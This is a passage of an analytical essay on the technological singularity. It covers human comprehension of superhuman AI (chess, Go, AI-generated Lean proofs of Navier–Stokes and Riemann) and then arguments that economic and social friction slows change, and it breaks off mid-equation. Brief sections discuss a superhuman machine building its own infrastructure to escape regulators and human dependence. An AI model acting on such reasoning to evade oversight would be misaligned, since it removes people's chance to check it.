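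An event can therefore have a date relative to a specified observer. For the incomprehension definition, the specification must include how long the observer may study the technology. The milder version also needs a threshold, and nothing in the technology favours one threshold over another. If specialists given a year could explain 90% of new drugs today, and that share fell steadily to 10% over 30 years, a threshold of 50% would put the singularity 15 years from now, and a threshold of 25% would put it about 24 years from now.

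The stronger version, in which no unaided human could ever follow the explanation, avoids an arbitrary threshold but is much harder to observe. If specialists failed to understand a machine's design, a better teacher or another decade of work might still help them succeed, so no record of failure, however long, would prove that the explanation was out of human reach. Sullivan held that all minds like ours can comprehend the same things, and added as a corollary that he might never know if he was wrong. Vinge's list of possible futures similarly included one in which the singularity does not happen "or is not recognizable".

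## Tests of how well people follow machines that outperform them

A single success in understanding a machine is more informative than any number of failures, because if one person learns a method that a superhuman machine discovered, that method was within human reach. Chess and Go are good places to look for such successes, because the best programs beat every human player and anyone can replay the programs' games.

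### Chess and Go

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract new chess concepts from the program and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters worked on these positions, and all four got better at solving them. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people lack, and that people can learn it.

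Four players are a very small sample. If each had been as likely to get worse as to get better, there would still be a one in sixteen chance that all four improved. Practice on similar positions could also account for some of the gain. More fundamentally, the study could teach only the concepts its method extracted. A believer in Vinge's wall would expect the method to fail to extract the really alien parts of AlphaZero's play.

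Go offers a much larger sample. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They rated each move by using a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's own choice. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 for every move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became more closely associated with good play.

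The professionals gained something from the machines, but it may not have been understanding. The study scored their moves with a program much like the ones they trained with, so a player who memorized the replies it rated highest would score well without knowing what they were for. The study would also credit a player with a novel move for being the first to copy a program's new idea. Since it compares play before and after the programs arrived, it can't rule out other causes, which is why Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have" prompted the change. Their data end in 2021, five years after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

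Together, the two studies show that people can follow some of the methods machines use in chess and Go, but neither suggests that people learned to predict the machines' moves in detail.

Games also make it unusually easy to learn from a machine. The rules are short, both players agree on what counts as winning, and a program can assess any position within seconds, so a pupil who has misunderstood a lesson soon finds out. A doctor who followed a superhuman treatment plan might wait years to see whether it worked, and even then might not know whether the plan or luck was responsible. The grandmasters' progress shows that people can learn from a superhuman machine, but it is weak evidence about fields where feedback is slow and people dispute the goal. Mathematics is somewhere in between, because mathematicians can strictly check whether an argument is correct but have no test of whether anyone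 has understood it.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical arguments for a computer to check. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The user states the theorem exactly and then writes out the proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, and it rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

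A correct proof can still leave its reader puzzled. The first few odd numbers always add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To prove that this never stops, suppose that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and

n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²,

so if the pattern holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. Since it holds for n = 1, it holds for every whole number. Lean would accept this argument, and a reader could check each line and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Pebbles supply the reason. Lay them out in a square with n on each side. To make the square one larger, you add n pebbles along one edge, n along the next and one in the corner, which comes to 2n + 1.

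A machine can produce a proof of millions of lines before anyone has found a simple explanation of why the theorem is true. People then need some other reason to trust the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed asking about any Lean proof written by an AI. Does the formal statement match the problem that people had in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not some other? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a person, who has to read only the statement and its definitions. Someone can therefore establish that a theorem is true without being able to follow any explanation of why.

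### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which the equations break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, costing roughly $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

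OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR generally took the result to be correct. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the manuscript "is not written for humans" and that it didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

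Poor writing explains much of this. Gómez-Serrano thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting, which suggests he believed people could understand its ideas. People were also already close to an answer. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had been working towards one with the help of AI tools. Buckmaster told NPR he believed OpenAI had been tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denied using their prompts or proofs.

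Readers who hoped the Lean code would help them with the manuscript had a further problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the two do not contain the same proof. It also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation into Lean requires, is in general harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in general. The theorem is about resolving ambiguities in every possible text, so people may still translate a particular paper correctly. But a successful Lean check certifies only the Lean proof, and the manuscript's argument may still be wrong.

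Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If they did, mathematicians who study the manuscript are trying to understand a proof that nobody has certified.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. But the company didn't publish its prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*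 quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that people should treat the single-prompt claims as unverified until others could test the model.

About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People had to check the others by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised another 14 to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Together,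 the withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or 2.4%, but the count of known errors depends on how many manuscripts people have read closely. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expected some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The quality of the writing varied widely, and so did opinions of it. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. The incomprehension definition needs this kind of failure, in which a specialist can't follow a machine's explanation. But he had spent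 only a short time with the manuscript, and the model may just explain badly. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to rewrite the manuscript clearly and let him try again.

Experts have already been able to follow some of OpenAI's earlier results. Scientific American reported that mathematicians and computer scientists spent several days going through a nearly 250-page paper on problems that the company's model Astra had tackled. They found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent human papers without properly citing them. They probably could not have traced those ideas without understanding the arguments.

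On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles and forces, has a sound mathematical basis. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, other people can't understand the proof because they can't see it, so their not understanding it isn't evidence of a limit to human comprehension.

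### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below a given size strays as little as possible from a known estimate (Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*). Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper. He had chosen the approach, but Claude supplied key steps, and he admitted that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*).

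Checking the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had also confirmed that it proved the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted.

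At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read the proof's 17 million lines. But much of that length was unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published a version of about 76,000 lines. At the same pace, a person could read that in under four weeks. They also published a version of about 300,000 lines, written to be easier to follow. The length of a machine's first proof is therefore a poor measure of how hard its ideas are.

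Explanations in ordinary mathematical language soon appeared too. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published an account that sets out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by high powers yet cannot be very large. The conflict between these requirements leads to the estimates that the proof needs. Readers who are not number theorists can get some sense of this idea. Rubinstein's account still had gaps where nobody had yet put intermediate results into a readable form. Two other expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, followed the proof step by step, but no independent person had fully reviewed them by the end of November.

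AI systems helped to write all three of these accounts, but the incomprehension definition concerns what people can understand without such help. The accounts may still count, because a student who learns a proof from a teacher can understand it afterwards without the teacher. A fair test would be whether, without AI, mathematicians could explain the argument to one another and use its ideas to prove something new. No evidence from the first ten days shows that they could.

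Mathematicians disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that "the work on RH can begin". Another proof announced the same day, this one written for people to read, was apparently harder to get right than Alpöge's, which nobody had read. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and Conrad had spent months reading it. About eight hours after the draft appeared, Ravi Vakil, who had posted it, said that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

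Almost no one had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and many published results already assumed it, so specialists had predicted the outcome and lacked only the reason. Computer scientists had also long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem, but on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof. If the disproof holds up, the experts were wrong about the outcome too.

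Mathematicians can use Lean to check a formal proof they can't follow, but few other fields have such a clean test. Medicine has no equivalent, since a clinical trial takes years and covers only the effects that someone thought to measure. People who can't follow the reasoning behind a new drug would therefore have a weaker way to check it than people who can't follow a proof.

### Forecasts as a measure of the prediction horizon

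Researchers can look for the prediction horizon, past which forecasts are no better than guesses, by comparing old forecasts with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, it is (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so forecasters who average more than that did worse than if they had given 50% for every question.

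Some prominent forecasts about AI and mathematics would have scored badly. Prediction markets gave an AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, before the end of 2025. That July, OpenAI reported a gold-level result of 35 points out of 42, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. If that counts as a yes, the markets' score was above 0.64. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in 2026 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The Riemann proof would give them a score of 0.81. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

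Both scores are open to some doubt, because the markets' question had slightly stricter criteria than OpenAI's own test and "solved" can mean several things. Before it will consider a prize, the Clay Institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. By that standard, a problem first solved in 2026 could not count as solved until 2028 at the earliest.

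Benchmarks leave less room for such disputes because they produce a number. In results that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2026, the median expert had forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a collection of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems. A single set is thin evidence, but this forecast, like the others, underestimated progress.

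These cases don't establish where the horizon lies. Journalists write about forecasts that failed spectacularly, and events that good forecasters give a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. To measure the horizon, researchers would need several hundred resolved questions, including dull ones on which nothing happened, sorted by how far ahead people made the forecasts. Suppose the average Brier score was 0.10 for forecasts made three months ahead, 0.18 for one year and 0.25 for two years. The horizon would then be about two years, judged against a guess of 50%, which always scores 0.25.

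Consistent errors would also be easier to correct than random ones. If experts regularly forecast about half of a machine's actual score, anyone can improve their forecasts by doubling them. Doubling the forecast of 14% gives 28%, which is 5 percentage points below the actual result of 33% instead of 19. At a true prediction horizon, no such correction would work, because forecasts would be unpredictably too high or too low.

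Forecasts of this kind test only whether people can predict what machines will be able to do by a certain date. They don't cover the effects of those abilities. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes, for example, that the Riemann proof has no immediate practical applications. Someone who had predicted its date exactly would have learned almost nothing about how most people would be living a year later.

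## The argument that economic and social friction prevents a singularity

A proof or a drug design can sit in a laboratory for years without changing anyone's life. Critics of the singularity start from this gap between what a machine can do and what the world does with it. They rarely set their argument out step by step, but their objections fit together like this:

1. A new technology changes the world only after people and organizations adopt it.
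2. Adoption takes money, cooperation and physical work, which don't speed up just because a machine thinks faster.
3. Rapid change also splits societies, provokes resistance and leaves behind systems that don't work together, all of which cause further delay.
4. A superhuman machine could not quickly do away with these delays.
5. Therefore even superhuman AI would change the world gradually.
6. People can keep up with gradual change.
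7. Therefore no point will come past which people cannot understand what is happening.

Most of the critics argued for the first five claims, which concern speed. They seldom argued for the sixth, that people can keep up with gradual change, although whether a singularity occurs under the incomprehension definition depends on it.

### Max More's Surge

The philosopher Max More made the fullest early case in his comment in the 1998 discussion. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow almost automatically and whether everything would then change within weeks.

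More argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and get lost in long chains of reasoning. It would also still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, and they have not yet used it to make themselves more intelligent. One AI might think much faster than one researcher, but a community of researchers can also gain speed by dividing up the work. He therefore thought that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

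More argued that we should expect "a Surge, not a Singularity". Even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, he expected its effects to be gradual. To change the world, it would need plenty of money and the help of people, companies and other machines, and most of the time it would have to work at their pace. It would speed them up a little, and so slightly speed up the whole economy. He thought a few superintelligences would make little difference, while large numbers of them would bring faster change but still no break with the past.

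More's case is strongest against a transformation within days and weaker against one within ten years, partly because it depends on how many superintelligences there are. A company can copy a program onto as many computers as it can afford, as OpenAI did when it set some 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. More and Vinge also disagree less than the slogan suggests. A Surge that took 20 years and ended with superhuman minds throughout the economy would be a singularity by Vinge's definition, since in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he allowed for a soft takeoff lasting years.

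In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the jump to superintelligence the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that a machine with every human ability would be well above human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined a combination of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue that could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and then check a million moves in a fraction of a second. A machine that perceived program code as directly as we see shapes would have a similar advantage in rewriting itself.

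Whether the rewriting would keep going depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If every gain in intelligence lets the machine make a further gain of at least the same size, improvement continues. If every gain is half as large as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the first gain, and the machine stalls. Yudkowsky admitted that it might stall at the human level, since people are all of roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck there. He guessed that a machine would get stuck earlier if at all, and that it would stay at the human level for ten years at most. He had no measurements to support these guesses, and he subtitled the page "A Series of Educated Guesses".

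Yudkowsky had less to say about money and slow partners. He expected a superintelligence to create "rapid infrastructure", chiefly nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that would build whatever it designed without waiting for human factories. Nobody has yet built such machines. In a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, he said he was relying on the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for this idea and had only an amateur's grasp of it. More had already said that physical change would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came first.

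### Experiments, capital and customers

The technology writer Kevin Kelly wrote in *Thinkism* that if people recognized a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, "not much" would happen the next day. Enthusiasts had described a machine that works out how to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories and receives the parts of its first nanodevice by courier two days later. Kelly thought they were confusing intelligence with work. He calls the belief that thinking alone can solve problems "thinkism".

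According to Kelly, nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything ever published about them, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but someone still has to check the simulation against slower experiments on real cells.

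Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, of which researchers spend four thinking and six waiting for results. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total to six years, making development only about 1.7 times as fast. But better thinking can also reduce the waiting. If the six years consist of six one-year experiments, five of which contribute nothing to the treatment, a machine that picked the right experiment first would need only one year. The necessary experiments set a minimum time, which may be far shorter than the time people take now.

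A reader of Kelly's essay objected that biologists and economists already experiment on detailed models of the world, and that with a good enough model, a machine could run experiments just by thinking. Protein structure is a partial example. DeepMind's program AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most known proteins in far less time than a laboratory needs to measure them, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent about half a century collecting. Kelly's argument therefore holds except where a machine can work very fast from data that already exist.

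The novelist L. E. Modesitt argued in *The "Singularity" or "Spike" That Won't Be* that the obstacle to a singularity is money. He claimed that how fast and how widely a technology spreads is inversely proportional to the capital it requires. Engineers can build personal helicopters, but hardly anyone owns one, and no supersonic airliner followed Concorde. Mobile phones, by contrast, reached many poor places that had few or no landlines. He doubted that the world had the resources to pay for a singularity, especially because more capable technology tends to use more energy in total even when each device is more efficient.

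Modesitt's rule also implies that a cheap technology will spread quickly. An AI system is expensive to build, but its users can reach it through phones and computers they already own. The rule is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in robots and power stations than in software.

He also objected that believers in a singularity assumed everyone on the planet wanted to be connected and on call all the time, including shop workers worried about paying for basic health care. He argued that even a minority living a post-singularity life would need a growing number of other people to mind their children, treat their illnesses and produce their food. This second objection holds only if machines can't do those jobs, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

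Capital may not stay scarce either. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, distinguished the familiar slow growth, in which people's preference for having things now rather than later limits how much they invest, from fast growth, in which only the world's total wealth limits investment. Based on historical trends, he thought the switch to fast growth might come in about a century and a half. On this view, a shortage of investment delays explosive growth but doesn't rule it out.

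Sterling doubted that anyone would want to pay for a singularity. In his 2004 talk, which Stewart Brand summarized, he said the idea had "no business model". He observed that computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not, and that the world was running short of water. In a 2013 piece for the website Edge, he wrote that no major power group was interested in provoking a singularity and that all its symptoms were absent. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Bruce Sterling on the AI mania of 2023*, Sterling still expected "a hangover rather than a singularity" that year, once the excitement over AI had passed.

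The objection about customers has become less convincing. At OpenAI's public prices, its Navier–Stokes proof would have cost several times the prize for solving the problem. The objection also assumes that somebody has to want a singularity, but a company that only wants to sell a slightly better machine each year could cause one.

### Groups that pull apart

Friction doesn't slow everyone equally. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Sandberg asked what would happen if technology accumulated faster than knowledge of it could spread. He wrote that rich groups can hire the scientists and engineers who will make them even richer, while researchers in many poor countries could not afford the important journals in their fields.

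A small model shows how faster growth would affect the gap. Let the leading group's technology grow by a fraction g each year. Let a second group have no inventions of its own, but each year adopt a fraction d of whatever the leaders have and it lacks. The followers' technology then settles at a constant share of the leaders':

share = d / (g + d)

If g is 3% and d is 10%, the followers have 77% of what the leaders have and are about nine years behind. If the leaders' growth jumps to 30% a year while d stays the same, the followers' share falls to 25%, even though they are about five years behind. A country could therefore be fewer years behind the leaders even as its people fall further behind in what they can do.

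Sandberg also described forces that narrow the gap and would raise d in the model. Published research lets latecomers skip expensive work, and trade gives advanced groups a reason to teach their customers and partners. In the 1980s Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 it was so common in Sweden that owning one no longer indicated a person's status. Judging by his figures, new technologies were spreading faster and faster.

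He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in every field at once, because the specialists it needed would make it a large group. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. But he was thinking of human specialists. If one machine could do the work of a specialist in any field, a single company might be enough.

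In a post that Finney and colleagues reprint, Finney described what a divided society might be like. New ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead as fast as possible, others would hang back, and others would try to hold everyone together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide past one another. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this, because people have always had many more ideas than they could put into practice.

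Hanson's reply counts against an explosion, because if absorption already limits growth, having more ideas to absorb will not raise it much. But the reply also weakens the argument from friction, because past growth rates already include the effects of slow absorption. Anyone who extends those rates into the future and then subtracts something for friction counts it twice. Neither point holds if the new ideas include better ways of absorbing ideas.

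Fragmentation gives no reason to think that the leaders would slow down. Vinge could imagine a new kind of "third world" spread through every country, perhaps city block by city block. Benford believed that some "resistive term" always stops a real process from running to infinity, but he still thought that a few people might pass beyond everyone else's view. Sterling expected several singularities on different schedules, with the people inside each one finding most things banal. Under the incomprehension definition, a divided world could be harder to understand than a uniform one, because people in the slower groups might struggle to follow the human engineers in the faster ones, let alone the machines.

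### Resistance, conflict and collapse

Societies might also stop the process, either deliberately or by falling apart. The novelist David Brin, another of the 1998 commenters, saw three possible futures: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages risky exploration. He wrote that a singularity could not happen if only "centrifugal forces" were acting. For example, the suspicion of authority that keeps a free society healthy could grow until people mistrusted even their best institutions, and Western civilization might then break apart. Brin nevertheless considered a singularity very likely. Weapons of mass destruction were spreading to smaller and smaller groups, so he thought that sanity and wisdom had to grow quickly too, and he found the alternative "too awful to accept". That is a good reason to hope for a singularity, but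 it is weak evidence that one will happen.

In his 2007 talk on futures without a singularity, Vinge described two dominated by disaster. "A Return to MADness" is named after mutual assured destruction, the threat by which nuclear powers deter one another. Vinge recalled that between 1970 and 1990 these powers could have used tens of thousands of warheads within days, and he feared that environmental stress might bring back such a confrontation. In the "Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. In his peaceful alternative, the "Golden Age", population gently declines and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, but he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

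Collapse would prevent a singularity at least for a while, though Sandberg thought the delay would probably be temporary. Some techniques, such as the recipe for Roman concrete, vanished with the societies that used them, but human knowledge as a whole has kept growing as many civilizations rose and fell. A critic who relies on collapse also gives up the comforting part of the friction argument, in which institutions slow change while ordinary life continues.

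People could also slow technology deliberately. Sterling suggested a "Relinquishment Nobel" to honour scientists who hold back from dangerous work. He thought commercial pressure might instead ruin the prestige of science by turning researchers into mercenaries, though this would still be dangerous. If a singularity technology levelled a few cities, he expected a world government to hunt down the people who worked on it.

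Any such restraint has to cover nearly everyone. Yudkowsky considered a future in which all of humanity agrees to become more intelligent slowly and in step, and predicted that cheaters would break the agreement. Vinge described two states that both believe the first to build a superintelligence will win for good. Each spies on the other, the race comes down to its final hours, and both take very large risks. Conflict would then speed up the last stage instead of halting it. Neither writer gave evidence about what governments do in practice, but both pointed out that the friction argument requires resistance to slow the fastest developer, not just the average one.

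### Systems that do not fit together

On 15 September 1998, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes from most to least likely, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first. Finney and colleagues record that his second was no singularity, because people would never get beyond software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. Vinge took this form of friction more seriously than any other.

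His reasoning was that hardware might keep improving while software did not. In his reply to More, Vinge proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The Counterpoint holds that the most a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware:

E = k log H

If this were true, a computer a million times as powerful as an early machine would be only twice as useful as one a thousand times as powerful, since log 1,000,000 = 6 and log 1,000 = 3. Doubling its usefulness again would take a computer a trillion times as powerful as the early machine. Even if hardware power kept doubling every two years, usefulness would rise by the same small amount each time. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had not said how to measure the effectiveness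 of software.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described how such a failure would look to people living through it, in a period he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money could hide the failures. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once, whereas a human controller's error can bring two together. After enough such failures, customers would stop asking for faster chips that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would stop developing them.

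Separately built systems can be too hard for people to manage even on a much smaller scale. After his father-in-law died, Modesitt and his wife tried to sort out the automatic payments he had set up. They could not find out where some of the money was going, and several companies kept charging him for services after his death. The banks stopped the withdrawals only when the couple threatened legal action and closed some of the accounts. Each system probably did what its designers intended, but nobody was responsible for how they worked together.

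Vinge also proposed a test for which future was coming. If programmers went on writing deterministic software line by line, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came from non-deterministic, biological methods, and in 10 or 15 years people could best describe them in animal terms, a singularity was more likely. The second description fits present AI much better. AlphaZero's chess strategy, for example, came from its training, not its programmers. By Vinge's test, the Counterpoint, his second most likely outcome, now looks less likely than it did in 1998.

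However, the way around the complexity barrier makes the resulting technology harder to understand. Engineers who write a program by hand need to understand at least its parts before it will work, while those who train a system need only see that it performs well. If growing complexity stops people who insist on understanding what they build, the barrier will be passed by people who don't.

### Whether machines could do the adopting

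These delays may matter less if the new technology can install itself. Vinge expected an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new systems would be so much better and so easy to set up that owners would have to adopt them, whatever they had spent on the old ones. He also disagreed with Benford's view that superhuman beings would still depend on everyone else for physical power, and thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

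How far this reply succeeds depends on what causes the delay. A hospital that replaces its records system has to move the data, rebuild the links to the laboratory and the pharmacy, and teach the staff. A capable machine might do most of this in a week. It would not shorten the budget committee's deliberations or the regulator's review, nor would it shorten the wait if doctors want to watch for six months to see whether patients come to harm. More's and Kelly's arguments still hold for delays caused by deliberation, review and observation, even if machines take over all the labour.

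A machine might avoid the committee and the regulator by building somewhere else, as Vinge's reply to Benford implies. But it would have to build its first power stations and chip factories with existing equipment, suppliers and permits, so it would depend on human institutions at first. Friction affects how long that dependence lasts, which could matter a great deal to anyone who wants time to check what the machine is doing.

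Vinge suggested some signs that machines were taking over the work of adoption and research. The most effective research organizations would no longer have a crippling shortage of scientists and engineers. People would also face lasting unemployment that they could not escape by changing industries.

### Slow change and comprehensible change

Even if the critics are right that superhuman AI will take decades to change the world, people may still not understand the change. That depends on how long each new technology takes to understand and whether people can understand it at all.

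A hypothetical machine designs control software for electricity grids. Each year it produces a new version that is better than the last at preventing blackouts. Engineers need three years to understand a version, and they can study only one at a time. Without friction, the grid companies would install every version. After 15 years they would have installed 15, and the engineers would understand five of them. If caution, cost and regulation limited the companies to one new version every five years, they would install only three, and the engineers would have time to understand all three. Friction would have kept the grid comprehensible, even though nobody would understand ten of the machine's 15 designs.

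If instead no engineer could understand any of the versions, even with unlimited time, friction would still cut the number in use from 15 to 3. But the companies would be running their grids on three designs that nobody understands, and waiting another 20 years before installing the next one would not help. An economist would see only slow adoption and slightly fewer blackouts. In his 1998 post on social shear, Finney wrote that economic growth might not be the best measure of progress in such a world.

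| | Adopt every version | Adopt one version in five |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers need three years per version | 5 of 15 installed versions understood | 3 of 3 understood |
| No engineer could ever understand a version | 0 of 15 understood | 0 of 3 understood |

Vinge and Sullivan disagreed about whether the bottom row could describe a real technology. Yudkowsky argued that it could. He imagined a process that required a computer with at least a quintillion (10^18) internal states. That is far more than the number of connections in a brain, so he concluded that a person might follow small pieces of the process but could never represent the whole. He added that even a short program might have so many parts affecting one another at once that nobody could hold its workings in mind.

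Size alone doesn't prove his point. A balloon holds far more than 10^18 gas molecules, yet physicists understand it very well using a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, because the details average out. The grid software would be beyond us only if its details did not average out and no simpler description captured what mattered. Yudkowsky himself was inclined to bet that the outward behaviour of superintelligences would follow a few simple rules that anyone could understand, however obscure their inner workings.

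The economy could also grow extremely fast while engineers still understood every machine in it, for example if factories doubled their output of a well-understood robot every year. The speed of economic growth therefore does not determine whether people can understand the technology.

Two of the writers who imagined a slower future did not expect people to keep up in it. Vinge quoted "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially. He thought slower progress might give people time to begin catching up, but he suspected biological databases would still fill faster than anyone could analyse them. Kelly predicted that the singularity would always seem near, until one day people looked back and realized it had already happened. He thought nobody would anticipate its benefits and that people would take a long time to appreciate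 them.

Friction could protect understanding more directly if the people who cause the delay demanded explanations. If a regulator refused to approve grid software that independent engineers could not explain, for example, the designs in the bottom row would never be used. But buyers and regulators usually ask only whether something works and is safe, as doctors did with general anaesthetics.

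## What growth models say about friction

In his 1998 comment, Benford put the argument from friction as a mathematical claim, that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". Nielsen quoted the comment in full on the email list and drew attention to this sentence. Benford reasoned that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to pull away from the rest of humanity. He didn't write down an equation, but a short one can show what a resistive term does.

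### A runaway curve with resistance

With t in centuries, the runaway curve described earlier is

dx/dt = x²,

where x is the level of technology and starts at 1. It reaches 5 at t = 0.80 and becomes infinite at t = 1. Now add resistance that grows with the cube of x:

dx/dt = x² − 0.1x³.

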